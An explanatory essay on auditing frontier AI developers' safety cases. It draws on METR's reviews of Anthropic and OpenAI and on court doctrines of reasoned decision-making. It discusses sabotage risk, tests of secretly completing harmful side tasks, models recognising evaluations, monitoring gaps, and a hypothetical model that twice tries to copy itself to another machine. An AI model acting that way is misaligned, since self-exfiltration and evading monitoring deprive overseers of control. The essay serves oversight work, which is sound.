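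### What METR could not verify

For the pilot report, Anthropic estimated how much more effective compute it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is a measure of training that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic explained how it made the estimates, but METR could not directly verify them. Anthropic also redacted them from the public version, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement of them.

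A similar problem arose in 2026. Anthropic had used a language model to scan its reinforcement learning environments, the exercises in which a model learns by earning rewards, for anything that might encourage power-seeking. METR first rated the information about this scan as a significant issue. Anthropic then privately shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Its staff had done a basic check of those environments, and they didn't seem more worrying than the rest. METR lowered its rating to minor, but all the evidence still came from Anthropic, and METR doesn't report examining the environments itself.

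Staff opinions are even harder to check. To argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey in which none of 16 participants thought the model could be made to replace one within three months. METR pointed out that three of the 16 had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up. They may have misunderstood the question at first or felt pressure to change their answers. METR was very uncertain how much pressure had mattered, because Anthropic hadn't described the follow-up in detail.

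Under a PCAOB rule, when a company relies on its own specialist, such as an engineer who values an oil field, the auditor must consider whether the company could influence the specialist's judgement and, if so, get more persuasive evidence. The auditor must also test the specialist's data, assumptions and methods. A reviewer of the survey could similarly ask for the original answers and the follow-up messages, and then interview the five participants without their managers. METR recommended that Anthropic replace the survey with more rigorous ways to rule out dangerous abilities.

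Private disclosures can also cast doubt on other evidence. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly complete a harmful side task, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at this than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. Both standards similarly require financial auditors who doubt one piece of evidence to resolve the doubt and consider what it means for the rest of the audit.

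### How METR judged the redactions

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic redacted technical details about how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that it hadn't removed other text without marking it. METR agreed that the details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and that publishing them would do little or nothing for transparency or safety.

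METR made one significant request, which was for Anthropic to publicly summarise some redacted material explaining how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details of the differences between the models. METR judged that these were the only redactions material to its assessment. METR relied on information that the public can't see when it agreed that Opus 4.1 also posed a low risk.

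The 2026 report had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. For the fifth, it would have cited operational security as well as public safety. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but that none of the five would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

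A redaction review covers only what the company wrote in the report and then removed. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included information that it shared only in private messages. Some of this information mattered. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR objected that the report didn't analyse why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause. Readers of the two documents know that METR accepted an explanation, but not what it was.

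### What METR concluded, and why it published two reviews

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It found no critical issues, but eight of the 15 claims it rated had significant issues of analytical rigour. Its main objections were that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, which would weaken the results, and that Anthropic had offered very little evidence of the upper limit of the model's ability to act alone. METR said it would have been less confident in its agreement if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

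METR rated the adequacy of information as sufficient for all 14 claims to which it applied this test. It was checking whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, and whether a little more information would have cleared up any ambiguity. This differs from sufficiency in a financial audit, which means having enough evidence to support the conclusion. Anthropic could clearly explain a survey of 16 people and still have far too little evidence about what the model can do.

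METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25, and Anthropic responded with a revised report on March 3. METR kept its original review and wrote an updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for the new version. Two significant issues and six minor ones no longer applied, along with one that Anthropic had already resolved privately, but the overall conclusion stayed the same. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had argued as if misalignment would come mainly from reinforcement learning, when it could also come from other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic hadn't stated clearly enough, in testable terms, what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

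METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the February version because it assesses the report as METR first received it. Readers can compare the two 2026 reviews to see which arguments Anthropic repaired after criticism, whereas for the pilot METR published only its review of the final draft.

### Reviewing OpenAI's method before the results

OpenAI asked for a different kind of outside check before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Anyone can download this open-weight model and train it further, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could retrain it to reach the "High" level of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. To find out, OpenAI itself tried to make the model as dangerous as possible, a procedure called malicious fine-tuning.

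OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments. It gave one reviewer, METR (2025), an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft results and transcripts came from another model, o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss-120b that took the reviewers' advice into account.

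OpenAI wanted only recommendations about drawing out the model's dangerous abilities or adding tests, and they had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and achievable within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six of them as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test that involves finding errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the ProtocolQA result could be decisive. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was robust. An earlier version turned out to overstate performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI then trained the model on laboratory protocols that contained deliberate errors. METR also asked how often the model failed because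 it refused rather than because it lacked the ability, since a malicious user could train the refusals away.

The OpenAI model card lists which of the 17 recommendations OpenAI implemented and which it didn't. By OpenAI's count, it implemented nine, but the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. The difference may come from a highly urgent recommendation that OpenAI state clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR considered only partially addressed. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

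OpenAI describes the exercise as confirmation of its claims, but the missing criteria limit what the reviewers could confirm, because nobody can check that a score is below a threshold without knowing the threshold. The reviewers could still improve the experiment, and did so before OpenAI ran it on the model it was about to release. METR joined only after Anthropic had written its argument, but it could then judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the evidence.

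### Four levels of assurance

"External review" can mean anything from a look at a draft method to months of work with internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much a particular audit can establish.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
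| AAL-1, limited | Use of the model through an interface for a few weeks or months; written statements from the company; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the inside of key systems; full safety cases; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
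| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models for several years; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware checks; logs that reveal tampering; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

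At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence but assumes that the company isn't actively lying. In the example conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give, an AAL-1 auditor writes that it "found no evidence" of an ability, which is the wording of limited assurance, while an AAL-2 auditor writes that it reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

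METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports share features of both AAL-1 and AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues list unredacted safety cases among the materials for AAL-2, and METR had those. But they also expect an AAL-2 auditor to rerun some of the company's tests and interview staff in several departments. METR relied heavily on written answers and interviewed one employee in the first review, so its checks of internal evidence were closer to AAL-1.

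Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year with enough investment, that AAL-3 was at least very difficult, and that AAL-4 was infeasible at the time. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

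### One internal claim at each level

Suppose a developer's safety case contains the sentence "Our monitoring covers 95% of use." Before testing this claim, the auditor has to find out what it means. "Use" could refer to users, sessions or words generated, and might exclude the company's own staff. "Covers" might mean that software scanned a session or that a person read it. Suppose the developer explains that its monitoring software scanned 19 million of the 20 million sessions in June.

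At AAL-1, the auditor asks for this definition in writing, recalculates the percentage, compares it with the company's other documents and questions the manager responsible. These checks can catch an arithmetic mistake or a policy document that gives a different figure. If they find no problems, the auditor can report that nothing suggested the figure was wrong. They probably wouldn't reveal an error in the count that produced the 20 million.

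An AAL-2 auditor can sample the logs, for example by picking 300 of the 20 million sessions at random and looking for a record that the software scanned each one. If 285 have a record, the estimated coverage is also 95%, and the margin of error runs from about 92% to 97%. This is good enough if the safety argument requires coverage of at least 90%. If it requires 95%, the auditor can't yet tell whether coverage is high enough, and would have to check about 1,800 sessions to reduce the margin to one percentage point.

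A sample drawn from the company's list of sessions, however large, can't reveal sessions missing from that list. To check whether the list is complete, the auditor has to use another source, such as records of computing use or interviews with staff. Suppose an engineer mentions in an interview that employees use an internal version of the model, which the company doesn't monitor and didn't count. If employees ran 4 million sessions on it in June, coverage was 19 million out of 24 million sessions, or 79%. Every number in the original claim was accurate, but the claim was wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. In one version, which they call "portfolio blindness", an auditor examines the most visible system and misses a riskier one.

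An AAL-3 auditor would have had access to the internal version from the beginning, and would watch the figure continuously. If engineers redirected some traffic in August and coverage fell to 70%, the auditor would find out that month instead of at the next review. The audit would still depend on the monitoring records being genuine. At AAL-4, the auditors would check the hardware itself for computing that appears in no log, so a company would find it very hard to run a secret system outside its monitoring.

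At any of these levels, the auditor should ask which sessions make up the missing 5%. If the software skips sessions at random, it will scan about 95 of every 100 dangerous ones. If the company exempts one large customer from monitoring and the dangerous sessions all come from that customer, the software will scan none of them. The PCAOB's requirement that company data be detailed enough for the audit's purpose is useful here, because telling these two cases apart takes a breakdown by customer rather than a single percentage.

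## What courts require of a reasoned decision

The careful neighbour has now checked everything in the village hall committee's file, and all of it is genuine. The minutes of the meeting that approved the dance contain one sentence about safety: "The committee considered the evidence and agreed to let the room." She knows what evidence the committee had, but not how it got from a test with barrels of water to a decision about dancers, so she can't tell whether it had a good argument, a bad one or none.

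Judges face the same difficulty when someone challenges an official decision on a technical subject. They usually know less about the subject than the officials do, and the law doesn't let them simply remake the decision. In Bolinder's (2026) summary of the American position, a court should leave alone even a decision that seems unwise, as long as the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the purpose of the statute. Pierce (2026) writes in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that American courts have held officials to a duty of reasoned decision-making for over a century. This duty requires an agency to examine the relevant data and explain how they led to its decision. The court reviews that explanation, which is close to what happens in a support audit.

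### A rational connection between the facts and the choice

In 1977, the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit devices that automatically protect people in a crash. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, manufacturers were instead planning automatic belts for about 99% of new cars, mostly of a type that owners could detach and leave off. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on a significant benefit for a cost of about $1 billion, and cancelled the requirement. State Farm, an insurance company, and an association of insurers sued.

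In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices agreed that NHTSA had overlooked an obvious alternative, which was to require airbags if detachable belts wouldn't work. The agency still considered airbags effective but had not written one sentence about this option. The Court said that an agency doesn't have to consider every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already part of the standard that NHTSA was cancelling.

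The Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It also listed four ways in which an agency would normally fail the test:

- it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it completely ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- it gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence it had;
- it gave an explanation so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

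The justices split five to four over the seatbelts. NHTSA had said that it couldn't reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use. The lower court put the rise needed to justify the cost at 13 points. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars wouldn't start unless the belt was fastened, and because the buyers weren't typical. The Court left that judgement to the agency because deciding how far a field study generalises requires expertise.

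But discounting the surveys showed only that NHTSA lacked good evidence that seatbelt use would rise, not that it wouldn't rise. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore seatbelts some of the time, and an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. The majority thought these occasional users might well wear belts more often, and NHTSA hadn't addressed the point. An agency may act when the data don't settle a question, but it can't justify its choice just by reciting "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it does have and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more.

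The four dissenters thought NHTSA's explanation of the detachable belts was "by no means a model" but adequate, because the agency had acknowledged that belt use would probably rise a little and had judged the rise not worth the cost. Nine experienced judges applied the same test to the same document and disagreed about whether its reasoning was good enough, and two auditors of a safety case could easily disagree in the same way.

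The Court also held that an agency that reverses its policy must give reasons for the change beyond any it might owe for not acting in the first place. An auditor could ask the same of a developer that drops a test or raises a danger threshold between risk reports.

### Reasons given at the time

In court, lawyers defending NHTSA's decision offered reasons for rejecting an airbag requirement, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the likely public reaction. The justices refused to consider these reasons because they weren't the agency's reasons when it made the decision.

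This rule comes from a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility company, the Federal Water Service Corporation. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was deciding whether to approve the reorganisation, the company's officers and directors bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. Under the proposed plan, these shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price, but it still made them surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It believed that the courts' existing principles of fairness forbade managers to trade while a reorganisation was awaiting approval.

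In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an SEC order that stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The SEC had based the order on a principle it said the courts had established, but the majority found that they had established no such principle. The SEC argued that the order was still right, because it had learned from long experience of reorganisations how much control managers have over the timing. The Court accepted that Congress had given the SEC broad powers to deal with such abuses, but it sent the case back because the SEC hadn't relied on that experience when it made the order.

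A higher court will often uphold a lower court's decision that reached the right result for the wrong legal reason, because the higher court can supply the right reason itself. The justices couldn't do that for the SEC. Congress had asked the SEC to judge what was fair to investors, so a court that supplied the missing judgement would have been making the SEC's decision.

Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the SEC's reasons were already clear enough. He wrote that the Court could make the SEC use more words, but that it was hard to imagine how they would clarify anything. He also warned that demands for detailed findings could slow officials down and give judges a way to move from deciding law to deciding policy.

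Later events partly support Black. The SEC reconsidered the case, revised its reasoning and reached the same result. The dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947, and the SEC won in an opinion by Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent. The managers gained only a statement of the SEC's actual reasons from the first judgment, which they could then challenge.

### Evidence on the other side

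A decision-maker can give honest reasons at the right time and still leave out the evidence against them. American courts ask whether "substantial evidence" supports an agency's findings of fact, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Under one reading, which critics in 1941 called prevalent, a court could uphold a finding if the evidence for it was substantial, without considering the evidence against it. Congress later told courts to consider the whole record.

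The record is the material from the agency's proceedings, such as the complaint and the testimony, whether or not it supports the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide in *Universal Camera Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951) whether the record also includes an internal opinion that the decision-maker rejected. The Board found that the company had dismissed an employee because he testified in another labour case, and ordered it to reinstate him with back pay. The Board's examiner had recommended the opposite. The appeal court enforced the Board's order, and thought that it couldn't consider the examiner's rejected findings.

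The Supreme Court held that the appeal court should have considered the examiner's report. Judges must consider anything in the record that "fairly detracts" from the evidence for a finding, and federal law makes recommended and tentative decisions part of the record. The justices didn't say that the examiner was right. The company's witnesses had been inconsistent, and the evidence might have been enough to support the order. The justices sent the case back so that the appeal court could reassess the evidence, taking the report into account. They added that a court may not replace an agency's choice between two reasonable readings of the evidence just because the court prefers the other one.

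An AI developer may hold similar documents. For example, Anthropic gave METR a draft critique of its sabotage report, written by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. An auditor would make the same mistake as the appeal court if it set such a critique aside because the company's leaders had disagreed with it.

European judges have a broader test for technical evidence. In October 2001, the European Commission prohibited a merger between Tetra Laval, the world leader in drinks cartons, and Sidel, a French company that led the market in machines for making plastic bottles. One of the Commission's grounds was a prediction about market dominance, LawFuel reports. A lower European court annulled the prohibition a year later, and in February 2005 the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in *Commission v Tetra Laval*. The Court of Justice agreed that the lower court had properly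 explained why the Commission's evidence was incomplete and inconsistent, according to Agence Europe (2005).

The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but said judges must still review how it interprets economic information. They must ask whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions. A later judgment, published by Sdu, repeats this test. Fidelity checks and likelihood ratios help assess whether evidence is accurate and supports the conclusions, but not whether it is complete.

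This time, the Commission changed its decision when it reconsidered the merger after the lower court's judgment. In January 2003 it allowed the merger on several conditions, as Agence Europe reported in *Green light to Tetra Laval and Sidel merger* (2003). No one can therefore tell from a finding of inadequate reasons which way the new decision will go.

### Expert opinion with hidden data or weak data

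Michael Biestek, a former carpenter and construction labourer, applied for disability benefits because of a degenerative spinal disease, hepatitis C and depression. The judge at his benefits hearing needed to know how many jobs existed that a person in his condition could do sitting down. Erin O'Callaghan, an employment expert, testified that the country had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters. Her figures came from government statistics and her own labour market surveys. Biestek's lawyer asked to see the surveys, but she said they were part of her confidential client files. The lawyer suggested removing the clients' names, but the judge refused to make her produce the files in any form. Relying on her testimony, the judge denied Biestek benefits for the period before he turned fifty.

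In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), six U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected a general rule that an expert's testimony can't be substantial evidence if she refuses to hand over her data. Justice Kagan described a hypothetical expert with excellent qualifications and a history of sound testimony, who explains that she surveyed a range of employers by a well-accepted method. The expert answers every question convincingly, and nothing else in the record conflicts with her testimony. Kagan concluded that a reasonable person could believe this expert without seeing the surveys, and that declining to produce them would not weaken her testimony.

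Kagan allowed that an expert's refusal to produce her data may lead a judge to reject her testimony. This may happen if the judge has little other reason to trust the expert or finds her testimony doubtful, because the expert may be hiding something. Kagan also said that producing the data would be best practice.

Ballotpedia's *Biestek v. Berryhill* quotes the majority's explanation that Biestek had asked only for the general rule, so the Court did not decide whether the evidence in his own case was sufficient. The three dissenters would have decided that question. *Court rejects per se rule on cross-examination in Social Security disability cases* (Super, 2019) explains that Justice Gorsuch saw no justification for withholding the surveys. He thought the majority had considered a hypothetical best case instead of the real one, in which the expert had mostly just stated her conclusion. According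 to Courthouse News, he also argued that the agency had the burden of proof. Justice Sotomayor agreed that the expert's testimony was insufficient, though she accepted that experts may have legitimate reasons for keeping data private.

The majority's reasoning therefore gives a developer less protection than the result might suggest. An auditor who accepts a confidential estimate should be able to say what the developer's expert has in common with Kagan's hypothetical expert. Benefits hearings are also deliberately informal, whereas an expert witness in an ordinary federal trial must produce all the data she considered.

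In another case, the data were disclosed but too weak to support the experts' conclusion. After Robert Joiner developed lung cancer, he sued General Electric and other companies, claiming that exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, and to related substances had promoted the disease. His experts agreed, citing published studies. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge was entitled to exclude the experts' testimony.

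In *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*, as published in the Environmental Law Reporter, the U.S. Supreme Court examined the four epidemiological studies one by one. Two did not suggest a link between PCBs and lung cancer in the workers studied. The third concerned one type of mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had also been exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion that only the expert's own assertion connects to the data, and may find the "analytical gap" between the data and the opinion too great.

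In an earlier case, the Court had told judges to focus solely on an expert's methods, not the conclusions. Faegre Drinker's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022) describes how the Joiner judgment softened this instruction and the federal rules of evidence later adopted the new approach. The change matters to an auditor because a developer can use a sound method and still claim more than the method shows. Barrett's team found such a gap between DeepMind's tests and its claim about a deployed model.

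### How full the reasons must be

No safety case can include everything, so auditors have to decide which omissions matter. English courts have developed a standard for judging omissions in reasoned decisions, largely through disputes about planning permission.

Linda Porter, a Gypsy, had bought land and was living on it in breach of planning rules. When South Bucks District Council refused her permission to stay, she appealed to the government. The inspector found in her favour because of her chronic ill health, her status as a Gypsy and the lack of other sites. The Court of Appeal decided that the inspector had given insufficient reasons and had overlooked the fact that Porter's occupation of the land was unlawful.

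The House of Lords reversed this decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). In a passage quoted in Estates Gazette's *PP 2010/136* (2010), Lord Brown wrote that reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the decision-maker decided as they did, and what they concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". Estates Gazette reports that the inspector didn't need to mention Porter's unlawful occupation of the land, because nobody disputed it and the inspector's reasons for giving her permission didn't depend on how long she had been there.

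A decision letter can be fairly short because its readers already know what the dispute is about. The House of Lords also held that a challenge succeeds only if the missing reasons have substantially prejudiced the challenger, according to the swarb.co.uk summary of *South Buckinghamshire District Council and Another v Porter (No 2)*. In an earlier case, *Save Britain's Heritage v Number 1 Poultry Ltd* (1991), Lord Bridge said that when a discretionary decision leaves no particular issue of law or fact unresolved, a gap in the reasons matters if it creates substantial doubt about whether the decision had relevant grounds.

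In the State Farm case, the US Supreme Court said it would uphold an agency's decision of "less than ideal clarity" if it could reasonably make out how the agency reached it, but would not supply reasons the agency hadn't given. An auditor can likewise read a clumsy paragraph generously, but shouldn't supply arguments the developer didn't make.

### Eight questions for an auditor

An auditor can turn these judgments into a short list of questions about a safety case.

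| Question | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Can a reader follow each step from the facts to the decision? | *State Farm* |
| Did the developer consider the obvious alternatives and the important aspects of the problem? | *State Farm* |
| Did the developer rely on these reasons when it made the decision? | *Chenery* |
| Is the evidence still adequate beside the evidence against it, including internal objections? | *Universal Camera* |
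| If an expert has withheld data, what other grounds are there for trusting the opinion? | *Biestek* |
| How far does the conclusion go beyond the data? | *Joiner* |
| Is the evidence accurate, consistent and complete enough for the decision? | *Tetra Laval* |
| Does the developer say how it resolved the main disputed issues? | *South Bucks* |

The questions overlap. A developer that ignores a failed test has left the evidence incomplete and may also have left a disputed issue unresolved, but an auditor should record this as a single fault.

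### The questions applied to one paragraph

Imagine that a developer wants to let its model work on customers' computer networks. Its safety case contains this paragraph:

"In 200 test sessions on an isolated computer, the model never tried to copy itself to another machine. Our head of security has studied confidential customer data and estimates that fewer than one session in a million would lead to such an attempt. The remaining risk is very low, so we have approved release with full network access."

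The auditor has also seen some internal files. In a longer trial on a small network, the model twice tried to copy itself. An engineer then wrote a memo proposing that the company release the model without network access at first. When the auditor asks about the two attempts, the developer replies that its monitoring software would have blocked them.

The auditor first checks how far the data fall short of the conclusion. If the sessions were independent, 200 sessions without an attempt give a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate of attempts. The developer claims a rate of one in a million, about 15,000 times lower, and would need roughly three million clean sessions to show it by testing alone. The tests also ran on an isolated computer, and a model that finds no other machine may not try to copy itself to one. The test results therefore give very little support for release on a network,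 and the developer's claim depends almost entirely on the head of security.

Her opinion may still be worth something, since customers can have good reasons for keeping their data private. The auditor asks how she collected the data, how she calculated the rate, and whether her earlier estimates were right. The auditor also asks to see the data without the customers' names, as Biestek's lawyer did. If she can explain a recognised method and answers questions well, she resembles Kagan's imaginary expert. If she says only that the figure reflects her experience, the auditor should treat it as an assertion. In either case, her estimate of one in a million is hard to reconcile with two attempts in a single trial.

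The developer may be able to explain the attempts; perhaps the trial used an early version of the model, and later training removed the behaviour. But the paragraph leaves the attempts out, so it gives only the favourable evidence. The auditor doesn't have to agree with the engineer's memo, any more than the justices had to agree with the labour board's examiner. But the memo does show that staff disagreed about network access, which makes access one of the main issues the developer should have addressed. The memo also proposed a practical alternative, which the developer, like NHTSA with airbags, did not discuss.

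The reply about monitoring came after the decision, so the auditor asks for a document written before the approval that shows the developer relying on monitoring. If one exists, the paragraph is badly written but the reason is genuine. If not, monitoring may still make the model safer, but it can't justify the decision as the developer made it.

The paragraph omits the test computer's operating system and who ran the sessions. The auditor has no reason to object to these omissions if nobody disputes the missing details and they wouldn't affect the result.

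The auditor concludes that the reasons given do not justify full network access. The developer could withhold network access at first, or explain the two attempts and add evidence about monitoring. It might then reach the same decision on better grounds, as the SEC did.

### How far the analogy holds

Applying these judgments to AI developers is an analogy, not established law. Six of the seven concern decisions by public bodies, and the seventh, Joiner, concerns the evidence a judge lets a jury hear in a lawsuit. Statutes governed how the American agencies had to make decisions and how courts reviewed them. A developer that publishes a voluntary safety case has no comparable duty, so an auditor can call its reasons inadequate but can't call its decision unlawful on that ground. American lawyers are also debating the future of the agencies' duty, and Pierce presents the debate as a choice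 between a textual approach and a pragmatic one.

Bolinder insists that before a court examines an agency's reasoning, it must find a statute that gave the agency the power to act and decide whether the agency stayed within it. An auditor of a voluntary safety case usually has no such statute to consult. The nearest substitute is the developer's own policy, which may define acceptable risk and the relevant factors. But the developer can rewrite this policy, which an agency cannot do with a statute passed by Congress. If the policy changed shortly before a release, the auditor should ask for the reasons for both the change and the release.

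Courts' reasons for deferring to agencies apply only partly to auditors reviewing AI companies. In Universal Camera, the Supreme Court said that courts must respect findings by agencies whose experience gives them expertise that judges lack. AI developers also know their models better than outsiders do, so an auditor should hesitate to overrule a company's engineers about whether a piece of test software worked. But no legislature has asked the company to decide how much risk the public should accept, and the company earns money from releasing the model. Auditors may also be specialists, which weakens the main argument for deference.

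The legal threshold is probably also too low for safety cases. In Biestek, the Court described substantial evidence as "more than a mere scintilla" and said the threshold isn't high. That may be acceptable for estimating the number of sorting jobs in a benefits hearing, but it would be a poor standard for a claim that a model can't cause a catastrophe. Assurance 2.0 requires far more. Auditors can ask the same questions as courts while requiring stronger evidence.

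The rule against later reasons also needs adjusting for safety audits. The Supreme Court refused to supply reasons for the SEC's decision because Congress had given that judgement to the SEC. Whether a model is safe doesn't depend on who has authority to decide, and good evidence remains good if the developer finds it after the release. An auditor who ignored late evidence could leave the public with a mistaken view of the risk. It makes more sense to report it separately, as METR separated its agreement with Anthropic's conclusion from its criticism of the supporting evidence.

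Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, when the model was already in public use. A better argument in the revised version helps readers judge the model now, but it can't by itself show what Anthropic's leaders were thinking when they released it. An auditor would need internal documents from before the release to tell whether a revised passage gives a reason they had then or one added later.

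Courts can also compel a response. In the State Farm case, the justices required NHTSA either to consider the matter further or to keep or amend the safety standard in a way its analysis supported. A private auditor can only publish its criticism and decline to endorse the safety case. The law also required NHTSA to compile a record and submit it to the court, whereas an auditor often sees only what the developer agrees to show. A developer could agree by contract to answer every significant finding in writing before it releases a model, which would give the auditor a limited version of the court's power to send a decision back. South Bucks District Council could challenge the inspector's decision in court, but outsiders, including people the model might harm, still couldn't enforce the developer's contract because they wouldn't be parties to it.

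An auditor can act earlier than a court. The Supreme Court ruled in June 1983 on NHTSA's 1981 decision to cancel its requirement, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment on the Tetra Laval merger two years after the Commission had allowed it. An auditor who receives a draft safety case can ask for a missing reason before the developer decides, while the answer can still affect the release.

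## What an auditor can conclude when the reasons are thin

An auditor who notices a missing reason can ask for it, but the developer may decline to answer or may already have released the model. Many outside readers have only the published document. Its reasons are thin when the developer states a conclusion without enough evidence or reasoning for an outsider to test it. The auditor can still reach a verdict, but the fair verdict depends on what is missing.

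### Four kinds of thin reasons

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's reports on their tests for dangerous abilities. He found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which were often high, showed that the models were safe. The companies have since replaced those models, but several of the gaps he found are still good examples.

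Sometimes a developer gives no reason at all. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implies that they couldn't do so yet. But its o3 model did so well on one of its four biology tests that OpenAI thought the test was nearly saturated, meaning that scores were close to the maximum and could no longer show a model's limits. On the other three, by Stein-Perlman's reading, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain how it knew that a model with these scores lacked the ability to help novices.

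A developer can also name its evidence without showing it. When DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous weapons-related abilities, it mentioned open-ended red-teaming, in which testers freely try to draw out dangerous behaviour, but published only the results of six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no scores. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three.

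When an expert judgement is given without reasons, the reader has no way to check it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a suite of research tasks to rule out that a model was as good as an entry-level researcher. It set the pass mark at 0.6 "based on the evaluation suite designer's judgment" and didn't explain why 0.6 was the right number.

Finally, a developer may not say what result would have changed its decision. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's scores on cyberattack tests were low enough to suggest that its models weren't dangerous. But DeepMind gave no threshold, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it would have acted differently if the scores had been twice as high.

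An auditor can do something about each of these gaps unless no reason is given at all, which leaves nothing to test. If the evidence is named but not shown, it may be excellent, and the auditor can ask to see it. If the reason is an expert's judgement, the auditor can ask her to explain her method and her record of earlier judgements. If only the threshold is missing, the auditor can still weigh the test results as evidence for the claim, but cannot establish whether the decision depended on them.

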